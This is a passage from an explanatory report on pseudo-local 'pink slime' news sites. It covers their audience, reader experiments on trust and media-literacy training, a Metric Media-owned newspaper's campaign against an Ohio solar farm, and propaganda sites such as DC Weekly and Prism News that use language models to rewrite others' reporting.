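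The data on phone use are also limited. Greene and colleagues had only desktop data, which tend to over-represent older people. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock included phone and tablet browsers in their sister study, and found that 13 per cent of people visited an untrustworthy site on those devices, compared with 34.2 per cent on a computer. But people do much of their phone reading inside apps, which the tracking software could not record, so the lower figure is not evidence that phone users encountered less untrustworthy content.

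During the 2022 campaign, Metric Media also mailed printed newspapers to people's homes, and browsing studies could not count their readers. Moore suggested to Local News Initiative that the company might have turned to print because its websites were doing badly. Nikki Usher, who studies journalism at the University of San Diego, doubted that a mailer in the form of a newspaper would work much better than an ordinary mailer.

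People can now also encounter these sites' content through AI search summaries and chatbots, routes that barely existed when the two studies collected their data. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that around six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. A separate Pew survey that year found that 2 per cent of adults often got news from chatbots and 7 per cent sometimes did. NewsGuard's test before the 2026 midterms showed that chatbots cite pink slime sites, but nobody has measured how many people read such answers.

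All of these gaps make the audience look smaller than it was. They hardly affect the conclusion that few people visited the sites, but more people certainly came across the sites' headlines and claims, and nobody knows how many more.

### Newer data

No published study appears to measure the audience for pseudo-local sites with data from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is research on untrustworthy websites during the 2024 election, a broader category that includes many sites with no local disguise. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Dahlke, reports that the share of Americans who visited at least one such site fell from 44 per cent in 2016 to 26 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2024. Facebook's share of referrals had dropped to 3 per cent.

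*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which draws on 6 million visits by 1,069 adults, reports that the people who still visited untrustworthy sites in 2024 did so more often than before. It also reports that AI-generated sites reached more people than in 2020, though they remained a small part of the total.

It is reasonable to guess that pseudo-local sites also had a small audience in 2024. That guess is shaky for 2026, because NewsGuard's list of AI content farms more than doubled in one year and the browsing data are too old to show whether readership grew with it.

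### Small audiences in small places

National averages are also a poor guide to readership in any single town. Each of the 1,238 people in the 2020 study represented about 210,000 adults, so a county with 50,000 adults would on average have supplied a quarter of one participant. Even if every adult in that county had read a pseudo-local site daily, the study would most likely have recorded none of it. Greene and colleagues had data for individual counties, but they published county figures only for low-quality sites in general.

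A story on a little-read site can still spread widely. In May 2022 West Cook News, one of Metric Media's sites, falsely reported that the high school in Oak Park, near Chicago, was introducing a grading system based on race. The school denied it, but the story spread on social media and in national conservative outlets. The site later published articles in which Darren Bailey, a Republican candidate for governor, attacked the school.

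Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Penny Abernathy, who led Medill's surveys of local news, told Local News Initiative that the sites exist to post something divisive enough for social media to pick up, so their visitor numbers don't matter. Usher replied that these successes are as rare as other viral local stories. Usher is probably right about how rare they are, and the well-known cases are well known because they spread. But a network that can publish thousands of stories cheaply can succeed even if very few of them spread, and the school had to deal with the result regardless of how rare it was.

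To influence a dispute over a building permit, an article may only have to reach the residents who come to the hearing or the few officials who vote.

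## The reader experiments: whether people notice and what they prefer

Browsing records show who opened a page, but not how it affected them. A reader may notice that something is wrong with a pseudo-local site, trust it, prefer it to a genuine outlet, or change their mind about a policy because of it. People who write about these sites often confuse these four outcomes, but one can happen without the others, as when a reader distrusts a site and still repeats its argument at a council meeting.

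Researchers have tested the first three, sometimes with very few people. No published experiment appears to have tested the fourth for a pseudo-local site.

### Six days with a pseudo-local site

The Tow Center (2022) published the first study of how readers respond to these sites. In June 2021 its researchers recruited people interested in local news and gave each a site from Metric Media or a related network. The participants recorded a first impression, kept a diary for five days and then gave a final verdict. Ninety people from 35 states and Washington, DC, finished the study, and together they covered 73 sites. None had seen their site before, and they learned only at the end that the researchers were studying partisan networks.

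More than a third of the participants liked their site at first, mainly for its looks. A woman in Houston found hers easier to use than most local news sites, which she called "very frustrating to navigate between ads and paywalls". By the end, more than two-thirds had a negative impression, including some who had started out positive. Based on these figures, hardly anyone could have changed from negative to positive.

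The most common complaint was stale news. The networks had published much less since the 2020 election, and many homepages still led with a story from the previous October. On the day a judge sentenced Derek Chauvin for the murder of George Floyd, a site called Minnesota State Wire had nothing about it on its homepage. Many participants therefore rejected their site as a poor newspaper without necessarily noticing who was behind it. About a dozen participants saw a conservative slant at the start, and about a third did by the end. Only around 15 people, half of that third, suspected that a partisan organization ran the site.

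Even participants who noticed the automation could draw the wrong conclusion from it. A man in Indianapolis guessed on the first day that software was turning a database into articles, but he still thought the stories seemed "free of bias" because they were mostly numbers and contained few opinions. "It's just the facts, isn't it?" said a woman in Buffalo. Most participants called their site untrustworthy, yet a very narrow majority rated its coverage fair and balanced. The 2020 browsing data suggest that visitors almost never open templated stories, but the diaries suggest that these stories can reassure people just by filling the homepage around the political ones.

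About two-thirds of the participants did not try to find out who ran their site until the researchers asked them to. Fewer than a dozen found the reports about paid coverage. Failing to find an owner rarely changed anyone's mind, and none of those who had called their site trustworthy, fair and unbiased said it changed their view. Some became more confident. A woman in Dallas took the promise of neutrality on her site's About page as confirmation, and a man in Florida assumed that a non-profit publisher could have no political agenda.

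Two men did better by checking who had registered their sites' web addresses. Both sites belonged to the Record network, which covers the courts, and both had a broken About page. The men found that the owner was an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest lobbying organization. One said this made him more suspicious and helped explain how the articles were written.

The participants were not a representative sample, and the Tow Center does not claim that they were. About a third came from Texas and Illinois, because the researchers had found four sites there that still updated regularly. The task was also unusual, since few people return to an unfamiliar news site every day and write down what they think of it. Even the heaviest pink slime reader in the 2020 browsing data probably visited only once. The participants' first impressions, which were much more favorable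 to the sites, are therefore a better guide to ordinary reading than their final ones.

Stale pages are also a less reliable warning sign than they were in 2021. *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a sudden increase in AI-written local outlets around Boston in autumn 2026. An established one, South Shore News, covers local government meetings in 19 communities and charges for subscriptions. Such an outlet need not have a hidden sponsor, but a sponsor could use the same methods to keep a site current and local.

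### Whether a local name earns trust

Unlike a diary study, a survey experiment can isolate one feature of a site. Darr (2023), in *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, showed people the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. People rated the fake website as credible as the real station, and the fake newspaper as less credible than either.

The website result is more troubling because an invented outlet matched a real newsroom. The newspaper result is harder to interpret. The experiment included no real newspaper for comparison, so it can't show whether people sensed a fake or trusted newspapers less than television. Ratings also depended on when people gave them and on whether they preferred local or national news. Participants also had very little information to judge by. Like people scrolling through a social media feed, they saw a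 headline but had no chance to notice missing bylines or an old homepage.

*Can Americans' Trust in Local News Be Trusted?* reports survey experiments in which people trusted unfamiliar outlets more when the name contained a local cue. When people rated digital sources that covered their own community, they trusted unreliable ones that signalled a local focus more than high-quality ones that didn't. So at least some of Americans' trust in local news extends to unfamiliar outlets with local names. Pseudo-local sites still have plenty of that trust to exploit. Editor and Publisher's *Local news leads in trust, but Americans remain skeptical of journalists’ motives* reports a survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans had at least some trust in local news outlets, more than in major newspapers, network television or cable news.

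A badly chosen name can have the opposite effect. A Tow Center participant who lived in Traverse City, Michigan, called the name North Michigan News "a dead giveaway" because people there say "northern Michigan".

### Nearly half preferred the algorithmic site

Researchers led by Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca showed participants genuine and algorithmically generated news sites and asked which they would prefer to get their news from, according to Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Pink Slime Is On The Rise. Here’s How To Avoid It*. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46 per cent of participants given no advice preferred the algorithmic site.

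This figure, which has alarmed people, is a little less than half. Readers would split roughly evenly if they could not tell two sites apart or did not care about the difference, so the study gives little reason to think that automated news has a special appeal. It suggests that having real reporters gave the genuine sites only a small advantage, which is still a problem for newsrooms that have to pay those reporters.

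Yale Alumni Magazine suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with readers' existing beliefs often outweigh concerns about authenticity. It adds that pink slime sites can operate without intrusive advertising. The Houston woman's complaint about ads and paywalls fits that explanation, but readers can like a tidy page without believing it. Gallagher (2026), in *What is Pink Slime?*, nevertheless tells parents that the Yale researchers found people "often trust these fake local news sites more than real ones". The researchers asked which site people preferred, and a small majority chose the real one.

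### Tip sheets and training

DeLuca's team also tested a remedy by giving some participants a tip sheet with advice to check bylines and look for information about the site. These participants followed the advice, but 41 per cent still preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 46 per cent without the tip sheet. The difference amounts to about one in nine of the people who would otherwise have chosen that site.

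Even that small effect is uncertain, because neither published account gives the number of participants. If each person made one choice, a five-point gap would need about 750 people in each group to be statistically significant. If the effect is real, the tip sheet seems to have changed what people noticed more than what they preferred. Some may have recognised the automated site and still liked it.

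A longer lesson had a much larger effect, although on different outcomes. In *Digital Pink Slime*, Lepird (2024) tested 23 members of the defence community from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand during a multi-day exercise on online influence campaigns. She used social media posts because that is how people most often share the sites' stories.

Each participant judged 16 posts, four of them from pink slime sites and four from genuine local news. They then had a 31-minute lesson, adapted from material by the public broadcaster PBS, and judged 16 new posts. The lesson defined pink slime, showed several sites and taught four checks: reading the About page, searching for other coverage, following the article's links and consulting fact-checkers. Participants practised these checks on a false story about race-based grading in schools.

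| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pink slime posts correctly judged not to be by a local reporter | 21% | 86% |
| Genuine local posts correctly judged to be by a local reporter | 74% | 65% |
| Distrust of pink slime posters (1 = trustworthy, 5 = untrustworthy) | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Distrust of genuine local posters (same scale) | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Before the lesson, these people trusted pink slime almost as much as genuine local news, even though their work made them more alert than most. They clicked on about two-thirds of the links in each kind of post and were equally confident in their judgements of both. But fewer of them were fooled than the 21 per cent suggests, because Lepird counted "unsure" as a wrong answer.

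The gain is too large to be chance, but it may not last. Participants took the second test after half an hour of instruction about pink slime, when everyone would have been looking for it, and no untrained group took the same two tests. The best available comparison is from another part of the exercise, in which teams had to find an invented pink slime site aimed at the Philippines. Every team found it after the lesson, compared with only one team in five in earlier runs without the lesson.

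Lepird's study of 23 people is too small to establish her conclusion that teaching people about pink slime will not reduce their trust in genuine local news. The nine-point fall in recognising genuine local posts was not statistically significant, but her figures are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 30 points to a rise of about 10. Average trust in local news held steady, but the variance of the ratings almost tripled, from 0.36 to 1.04, so some participants may have come to trust genuine outlets less while others came to trust them more.

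Research on other kinds of media-literacy training has had mixed results. Longer courses can have lasting effects. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reports that adults who took one in Ukraine were still 13 per cent more likely to identify a fake news story 18 months later. Short tips can also help for several weeks, according to *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, but in that study's own test on cancer news, the tips made people more sceptical of accurate stories as well as inaccurate ones.

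A more basic problem is that most such training teaches people to spot falsehoods, while many pink slime stories are accurate but selective. *Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021) found that a social media campaign in Indonesia helped people recognise a false headline but not a misleading one. The test used only one headline of each kind, so the result is tentative.

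Some of the usual warning signs are also becoming less useful. Lepird considers a half-hour lesson impractical for the general public and designed a one-page alternative, *Signs of Pink Slime News*, from the IDeaS Center at Carnegie Mellon University. She has not tested its effect. The page lists missing bylines, reused headlines and the absence of a paywall as signs, but South Shore News charges its readers and many honest non-profit newsrooms are free to read. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) found that pink slime articles were shorter than genuine local news and used a narrower vocabulary, but anyone with a language model can ask for longer and more varied articles.

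Looking a site up elsewhere should remain useful for longer, because the operator doesn't control what other people write about it. After Lepird's lesson, 57 per cent of participants said they had searched for other coverage, while 78 per cent had checked the About page. The Tow Center's participants show the risk of relying on the About page, where an operator can write whatever it likes.

### Whether the sites change minds

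The four studies leave the policy question open:

| Study | Noticing | Trusting | Preferring | Changing one's mind on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Yes, through diaries and a search for the owner | Yes | Partly, by comparison with participants' usual local news | No |
| Darr | No | Yes, for a single headline | No | No |
| DeLuca | Partly, through use of the tip sheet's cues | No | Yes | No |
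| Lepird | Yes, by asking whether a local reporter wrote the post | Yes | No | No |

Courier Newsroom's own trial of a Facebook advertisement about abortion comes closest to testing the last outcome. But Courier is a poor proxy for an automated site with a hidden sponsor, and the trial could not isolate the effect of the local branding. Experiments with AI-written policy messages don't measure that effect either, because they test the messages without presenting them in a fake newspaper.

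Distrusting a site may protect readers less than expected. A participant in the Tow Center study from Plano, Texas, thought from the start that Dallas City Wire was not a legitimate news site. She then read an article there by Monty Bennett, Ashford's chief executive, attacking a local magazine that had reported on his alleged links to the network. "It feels like some content I might want to share," she said, though she also wanted to know who he was. Another participant, in Washington, recognised a hotel lobby's talking points in a story about the industry's losses. The Plano participant's remark isn't evidence that the article persuaded her, but it shows why studies need to measure readers' opinions separately from their trust.

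Chau Tong at the Missouri School of Journalism wants to know whether pink slime influences political beliefs and election results. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *The surprising truth about 'pink slime' journalism* describes her team's early work, which had examined content in 11 states by April 2025. Conservative politicians received more coverage in conservative states and left-leaning ones received more in Democratic states, with no clear overall bias. That challenges the usual description of these networks, but counting coverage of politicians would miss much of what the Tow Center found, such as stories that promoted a client's cause. Comparing coverage with election results also can't show that the coverage persuaded voters, since a network may write more about candidates who were already likely to win.

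An experiment could. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2021) offer a model, because their design combined material that altered a source's credibility with material that argued for a position on an issue. For a pseudo-local site, researchers could choose a policy on which few people have firm views, such as a county's proposed limits on data centres. They would ask participants for their opinion, wait a week or so, and then randomly give each person one of four things to read:

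1. An article against the limits on a pseudo-local site.
2. The same article on a genuine local newspaper's site.
3. The same article on the website of the industry group that paid for it.
4. An article about something else.

If the first group's views shifted more than the fourth's, the article changed minds. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much the disguise added to the effect, and naming the funder might remove that added effect. Comparing the first and second would show whether readers discounted the imitation. The researchers would ask about the policy again immediately and some weeks later. Only then would they ask whether anything about the site had seemed odd, because asking earlier would make people suspicious. As in the diary study, they would have to explain the deception at the end.

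Such an experiment would need far more people than the diary or training studies had. Suppose about half the participants support the limits and the disguise shifts support by three percentage points. Each group would then need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² people, or nearly 4,400, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Knowing everyone's earlier opinion would reduce that number, perhaps by more than half, but a small county still could not supply enough volunteers. The researchers would have to run the test in many counties at once and put a different place name on each copy of the site, much as Metric Media does.

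## The solar farm dispute in Knox County, Ohio

In Knox County, Ohio, a pseudo-local news company owned the main newspaper while the state was deciding whether to allow a large solar farm. The paper, the Mount Vernon News, attacked the project for about a year. Most of the evidence about the campaign comes from *Fossil fuel interests are working to kill solar in one Ohio county*, a joint investigation by Floodlight, ProPublica and the Tow Center that Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) copublished in October 2024.

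### The solar farm and the newspaper

The project, Frasier Solar, applied for a state permit in October 2023. Its developer, Open Road Renewables of Texas, wanted to put 840 acres of panels on farmland around Mount Vernon and generate up to 120 megawatts, according to Court News Ohio (2026). Nine landowners, mostly farmers, had signed leases worth a total of about $60 million. One said he could earn four times as much per acre from the solar company as from renting to another farmer. The project would pay local government up to $42.8 million over its lifetime, nearly half of it to Mount Vernon's schools, according to Knox Pages, a local online newsroom.

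One family had owned the Mount Vernon News since 1939. The paper employed about 15 full-time local reporters in the early 2000s, but by 2020 its owner, Kay Culbertson, was struggling to make payroll, and the building's back wall needed $250,000 of repairs. An acquaintance put her in touch with Metric Media, which bought the paper for at least $1 million. The company had never bought an established local paper before.

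Culbertson said the buyers had promised to keep everything the same for a while. Instead they ended daily printing, withdrew staff benefits and told employees to become contractors. Half the staff quit immediately. By 2024 the News came out once a week and had no local reporters or photographers.

Metric Media bought the paper before the dispute began, about three years before Frasier Solar applied for its permit, so it is very unlikely that the company bought it to fight the project.

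The paper's first article on the project, in autumn 2023, reported only that residents were "expressing their concern". Over the next year the News published at least 52 online stories about solar energy, 42 of them about Frasier. Solar was on the front page of 17 of the 40 print editions published in 2024 by the time of the investigation. Any local paper would have covered such a bitter dispute heavily, so the slant matters more than the volume. The investigators judged nearly all the stories anti-solar. Many quoted the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, but not the developer or the farmers who wanted to lease their land. The paper occasionally printed letters from the other side, including one in which Norma Butterfield (2024) complained of a "well-funded misinformation campaign".

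Some of the coverage was false or misleading. The News reported that Mount Vernon's mayor, Matthew Starr, had pledged to try to remove natural gas from the city. He had made no such pledge, but the editors refused to take the article down. In nearly a dozen stories, the paper used county commissioner Thom Collier's remark about solar panels at the county jail to imply that he supported Frasier. It never interviewed him for those stories. It also ran an article about his challenger, Drenda Keesee, a pastor whose land borders the site, with Keesee as the only source. She beat Collier in the March 2024 primary and had no opponent in November.

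Shortly before that primary, an unfamiliar eight-page newspaper called the Ohio Energy Reporter arrived in the mail. Every article attacked Frasier or solar power, and several came from the Mount Vernon News. The paper listed no owner.

### The evidence for a gas industry link

Knox County's largest employer, Ariel Corporation, makes compressors for natural gas. Tom Rastin, a retired Ariel executive, leads the Empowerment Alliance, which promotes gas and does not disclose its donors. His wife, Karen Buchwald Wright, is Ariel's chairman.

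A supposedly grassroots group, Knox Smart Development, appeared in November 2023. Twenty days after registering as a company, it held a "town hall" against the project in a thousand-seat theatre, with free food and alcohol. Its founder and only member, Jared Yost, had worked for Ariel two decades earlier, and an executive assistant at Ariel owned the group's website for a time.

The evidence for the connections varies a good deal:

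| Connection | Evidence | Reply or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Metric Media's network produced the Ohio Energy Reporter | Website source code, an internet address and business mailing addresses | Brian Timpone, who runs Metric Media, did not answer detailed questions |
| Rastin was a major donor to Knox Smart Development | Records and Yost's sworn testimony | Yost said that Rastin had not tried to steer the group and that the oil and gas industry "is not involved in our fight" |
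| Rastin and Wright arranged the town hall's main speaker | An interview with the speaker, Steve Goreham, who said he came as a favor to them | Neither responded to questions; Goreham said nobody paid him to speak |
| The Empowerment Alliance supplied a weekly column to the News | The column itself, and tax filings that include it in a publicity campaign costing at least $6.3 million | The investigators could not establish whether the alliance paid the paper |
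| Gas interests influenced the paper's news stories | Inference from shared messages, sources and timing | Ariel and Rastin did not respond; Timpone has previously denied that his outlets are partisan |

The last connection matters most and has the weakest evidence. No published document shows that anyone at Ariel or the Empowerment Alliance ordered or paid for a news story. Half of the Frasier stories in the News mentioned Knox Smart Development, which also advertised in the paper, but that could have happened without any instruction. A paper with no reporters tends to favor whichever side sends it the most copy, and the News mostly prints press releases and material that companies and community groups send in. Only 11 per cent of its stories since the sale credit a writer from Metric Media or a sister company.

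That explanation doesn't cover everything, though. In August 2024 Yost testified that Rastin was one of his group's biggest donors. The News ran two stories about the hearing without mentioning this. Someone chose to leave it out and to keep the false story about the mayor online, but neither choice shows that a gas company asked for it. Timpone might simply dislike subsidies for solar power. When the investigators contacted him, he replied that the News was working on a story about their efforts to promote "taxpayer-funded" solar businesses.

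The campaign also operated outside the newspaper. Wright bought 200 copies of Goreham's book attacking renewable energy, and local officials received copies with a note she had signed as Ariel's chairman. A conservative political committee texted residents, urging them to "stop the solar invasion" and vote for two anti-solar candidates for the county commission. CJR links the committee to a group that had run a pro-gas campaign but doesn't give evidence for the link.

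### Why residents opposed it anyway

Many residents opposed the solar farm for their own reasons. Preserve Knox County, a separate opposition group, has 165 members who own or live on land in the county, some of it next to the site. They worried most about losing farmland. "You can't eat solar panels," said Jim Boeshart, whose home would adjoin the arrays. They also worried about flooding in an area that already drains badly, about sandhill cranes and bald eagles, and about the sight of panels up to 12 feet high. They doubted the developer's promise to screen the view with trees.

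These are ordinary objections to a large development. The Ohio Department of Agriculture's representative voted for the project but also put concerns about farmland on the record.

The campaign may still have increased opposition. Jay Maners, a trustee of Clinton Township, recalled that few people came to early meetings about the project, and most who did favored it. Then "everything exploded", according to Kowalski's *An Ohio solar project overcomes local opposition and misinformation*. But this is one official's memory, and opposition often grows as people learn about a project. Maners also said that misinformation came from both sides. Opponents falsely claimed that taxes would pay for the solar farm, while supporters warned of rising energy prices.

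### How Ohio decides on a solar farm

A 2021 state law lets Ohio counties block large solar and wind projects before the state reviews them. Frasier was exempt from parts of that law, so the decision fell to the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state body. News coverage could have influenced its decision at several points:

1. The board's staff investigate the project and make a recommendation. They consider whether local governments object, so a newspaper can affect their report by putting pressure on township trustees.
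2. Residents send comments or speak at public hearings. Frasier drew more than 4,000 comments, triple the number for any earlier solar project in Ohio. A newspaper can prompt people to comment and supply their arguments.
3. Lawyers question sworn witnesses at an evidentiary hearing, which works like a trial. A false story has its poorest chance here, and this hearing is where Yost confirmed Rastin's donations.
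4. The board votes. For Frasier, its voting members included a county commissioner and a representative of the two townships, who both had local residents to answer to.

To grant a permit, the board must find that a project meets eight legal criteria, including that it serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Ohio Supreme Court has ruled that the views of residents and local governments are "informative" but "not determinative" on that criterion, as the Ohio Environmental Council (2026) noted in a brief supporting the project. In practice, the board had rejected other solar farms because every local government involved opposed them, although Kowalski found no such rule in Ohio's regulations. Under that approach, a campaign can defeat a project by winning over a few part-time local officials, without persuading the state's experts.

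### The approval and the appeal

The board voted eight to one on June 26, 2025, to approve Frasier Solar with 62 conditions. The townships' representative, Galen Smith, cast the only vote against it. He told Knox Pages that residents did not want the project and that he had "voted according to their wishes".

About 60 per cent of the people who commented had opposed the project, but the board considered the content of the comments as well as their number. It relied on Heidi Gorovitz Robertson, a law professor who testified for the Ohio Environmental Council. She found that half of the opponents' distinct arguments at the local hearings were inaccurate or lacked evidence. The permit conditions already dealt with about a third, and nearly a tenth were matters of opinion. Her analysis is a useful defence against a flood of repeated claims, but it counts arguments rather than people. It also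 offers little guidance on how much weight to give an opinion that contains no factual claim to check, such as a resident's preference for a view of cornfields.

The board also stressed that local opposition was not unanimous. Miller Township, where most of the panels would go, opposed the project, but Clinton Township and the county stayed neutral. Ben Dean of Preserve Knox County agreed that this was decisive. He blamed the outcome on the former county commissioners and Clinton's trustees, who had refused to speak out against Frasier.

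The county's neutrality was partly luck. By the time of the vote, Keesee was a commissioner, but a lawyer for the Ohio Ethics Commission had found that owning land next to the site barred her from acting against the project. Another commissioner, Bill Pursel, had a seat on the siting board for this case and so could not take a position beforehand. That left one of the three commissioners free to act. If Keesee had not owned that land, the county might well have opposed Frasier, and only Clinton Township would have kept the opposition from being unanimous.

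The same developer had less success in Morrow County with Crossroads Solar, a planned $98 million project. On December 5, 2025, the board's staff recommended finding that the project served the public interest, noting that one township, Cardington, was neutral. Three days later, a Cardington trustee changed his position, and the township voted two to one to oppose the project. The staff then reversed their recommendation. When lawyers questioned the staff's witness, Cardington's vote was the only specific reason he could give for the reversal, according to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026).

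The developer also found at least 34 comments against Crossroads that appeared to use false names or addresses. The board still rejected the project. Its order, quoted in PV Tech's *Rejected 94MW Ohio solar project ‘raises serious questions’ about process*, acknowledged the argument over the comments but cited "substantial local sentiment".

The campaign failed to stop the permit, but it may have helped block future projects. About six months after the August 2024 hearing, the county restricted new solar farms across most of its territory. But Ohio counties have adopted close to 40 bans on large solar or wind projects since the 2021 law, and presumably few of them involved a newspaper owned by Metric Media, so Knox County could easily have adopted its limits without one. Collier blames his defeat on people connected with Ariel, but no published survey shows why voters in a very conservative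 county rejected him.

The election came up again in the permit case when Preserve Knox County asked the board to reconsider. The group argued that the board should ignore Pursel's support for the project because he had not faced voters in 2024. Lawyers for a leasing landowner replied in *Brief of Ethan Robertson Contra Applications for Rehearing* (2025) that no precedent required the board to count only the most recently elected officials. If the board had accepted the group's argument, coverage that helped to defeat one commissioner could also have discredited the views of another.

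Preserve Knox County then appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, which scheduled oral argument for June 30, 2026. Its appeal concerns views, drainage, roads and wildlife, not the newspaper. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A decision on another project, Kingwood Solar, could matter more for future campaigns. The board denied that project a permit because local governments opposed it, and Columbia Law School's *Ohio's Clean Energy Siting Conundrum* (2026) argues that the case could change how much deference such opposition gets. Canary Media's *Ohio Power Siting Board asks court to punt on high-stakes solar case* (2026) reports that the board has asked the court to dismiss the case.

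### Buying a real newspaper

A pseudo-local site usually starts with an invented name and no readers. In Mount Vernon, Metric Media bought a newspaper whose name people had known for 81 years, and which already had a print edition and regular readers. Residents could come across its solar stories without clicking on an advertisement or search result.

Buying the paper is an expensive way to reach people. Mount Vernon has only 17,000 people, and the price of at least $1 million is roughly what Metric Media spent on Facebook advertising nationwide in 2024. The purchase makes more sense for a company that cares about one county's decisions or can sell access to the paper's readers for years.

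Once the paper was sold, residents complained that obituaries appeared after the funerals. Starr, a former sports reporter at the News, stopped reading it. "We call it the Solar Times," said Tanner Salyers, a city official. Without circulation figures from before and after the sale, nobody outside the company can say how many others stopped reading.

These readers could tell that the paper had changed, and its sale was public knowledge. They were much less likely to discover who was funding the opposition group it kept quoting. A subscriber who relied on the News would not have learned about Rastin's donations even after Yost confirmed them under oath.

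Bill Davis, a former sports editor, guessed from how the stories read that they were either AI-generated or written by someone in a Chicago office who had never visited the area. When the state approved Frasier, the Mount Vernon News based its report, *State approves Frasier Solar's solar-powered generation facility in Knox County*, on a news release. The photo caption misspelled the surname of Jennifer French, of the state utilities commission, as "Frencg", an error a language model probably would not have made.

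## DC Weekly, Prism News and other sites written by language models

By 2023 some operators of fake news sites had moved from copying and templates to language models. The best-documented switch happened at DC Weekly, a site that posed as a US news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. On September 20, 2023, its operators stopped copying other outlets' stories and began using a language model to rewrite them. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site that December. By then researchers had saved nearly everything it had published since June 2021, so the archive covers the site before and after the switch.

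### DC Weekly before and after the switch

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared DC Weekly before and after it began using a language model, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Before the switch, the site copied stories word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan US site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Afterwards, most of its stories were reworded from Fox News and Russian state media.

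One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and a few others contained notes about the operators' instructions. According to one note, the article took "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". The operators also had the model score possible source stories for importance, presumably to help choose between them.

Most of this material was filler, like the petrol-price stories on Metric Media's sites. It made DC Weekly look like a working newsroom, which helped the operators pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

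After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate cautious. They can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time.

Copying and pasting already took little effort, so the language model most likely raised output by giving the operators more material to copy. They had depended on a few outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With the model, they could add that slant to ordinary news reports and translate Russian ones.

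Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure is a poor test of that because it describes the mix of topics within each article, not across the site. A program sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated the share, p, of each article that belonged to each topic. The researchers then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if the article has a single topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. A site that ran one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would therefore score zero despite covering all of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers call "almost twice" as high, though it is an increase of about 55 per cent.

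A second test is easier to interpret. Another program scored how well each article fitted a simple statement, with higher scores for a better fit:

| Statement | June 2023 (copied) | October 2023 (rewritten by AI) |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

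Hamas's October 7 attack on Israel accounts for some of the change, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. These scores show that the site's subjects changed, but not that their range widened. The operators may not have planned the change, because they had started taking stories from Fox News and would have picked up its choice of subjects along with the text.

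Wack and colleagues tested the articles' persuasiveness in a survey of 880 US adults. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, laid them out as they had appeared on DC Weekly and asked people how far they agreed with the main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the website about equally credible with either kind. The operators therefore got far more articles with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. GPT-3 is many generations old, and a newer model would probably do at least as well and leave fewer notes in the articles.

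This survey comes closer to testing whether a fake outlet changes minds than any of the experiments on pink slime readers. But DC Weekly was local only in name, since it covered national and foreign politics. Nobody in the survey read the same articles without the DC Weekly name, so the result can't show whether presenting the articles as the work of a Washington paper made them more persuasive.

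Exposure did not stop the campaign. Within months it had built several similar sites that posed as newspapers from other US cities.

### Prism News

Prism News was a commercial venture whose owner advertised its use of AI. Prism Media (2026), the company behind it, announced on May 26, 2026 that it was running more than 200 publications across the United States. Some posed as local newsrooms, while others covered hobbies such as bonsai or addressed the staff of large companies. KPMG's US firm did not know about the publication for its employees until a reporter asked, according to Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026).

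The company was based in Tel Aviv and had four employees, none of whom appears to have worked in the media before. The chief executive, Dekel Valtzer, had founded an e-commerce company. Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026) names Flex Capital, a venture capital fund, as the lead investor. When the newsletter asked one of the fund's partners about the investment, he first replied that he hadn't heard of Prism.

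Prism did no reporting of its own. *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (Howard, 2026) described how Prism's Grand Traverse County site summarized a television station's story about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer who had never heard from Prism. Daniel Koren, who handled partnerships for the company, denied copying. He told Spin Class that the system gathered facts from several independent sources and wrote "a completely new article" from them.

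That description seems incomplete given the experience of digitalDrummer, a specialist site about electronic drums. Its editor, Allan Leibowitz, found that Prism had published matching articles for eight of the ten stories he ran between June 10 and July 15, 2026, including original interviews and test results. He had discovered Prism because Koren emailed to suggest that he share one of the matching articles with his readers. That article ranked drum modules using an out-of-date version of Leibowitz's own results.

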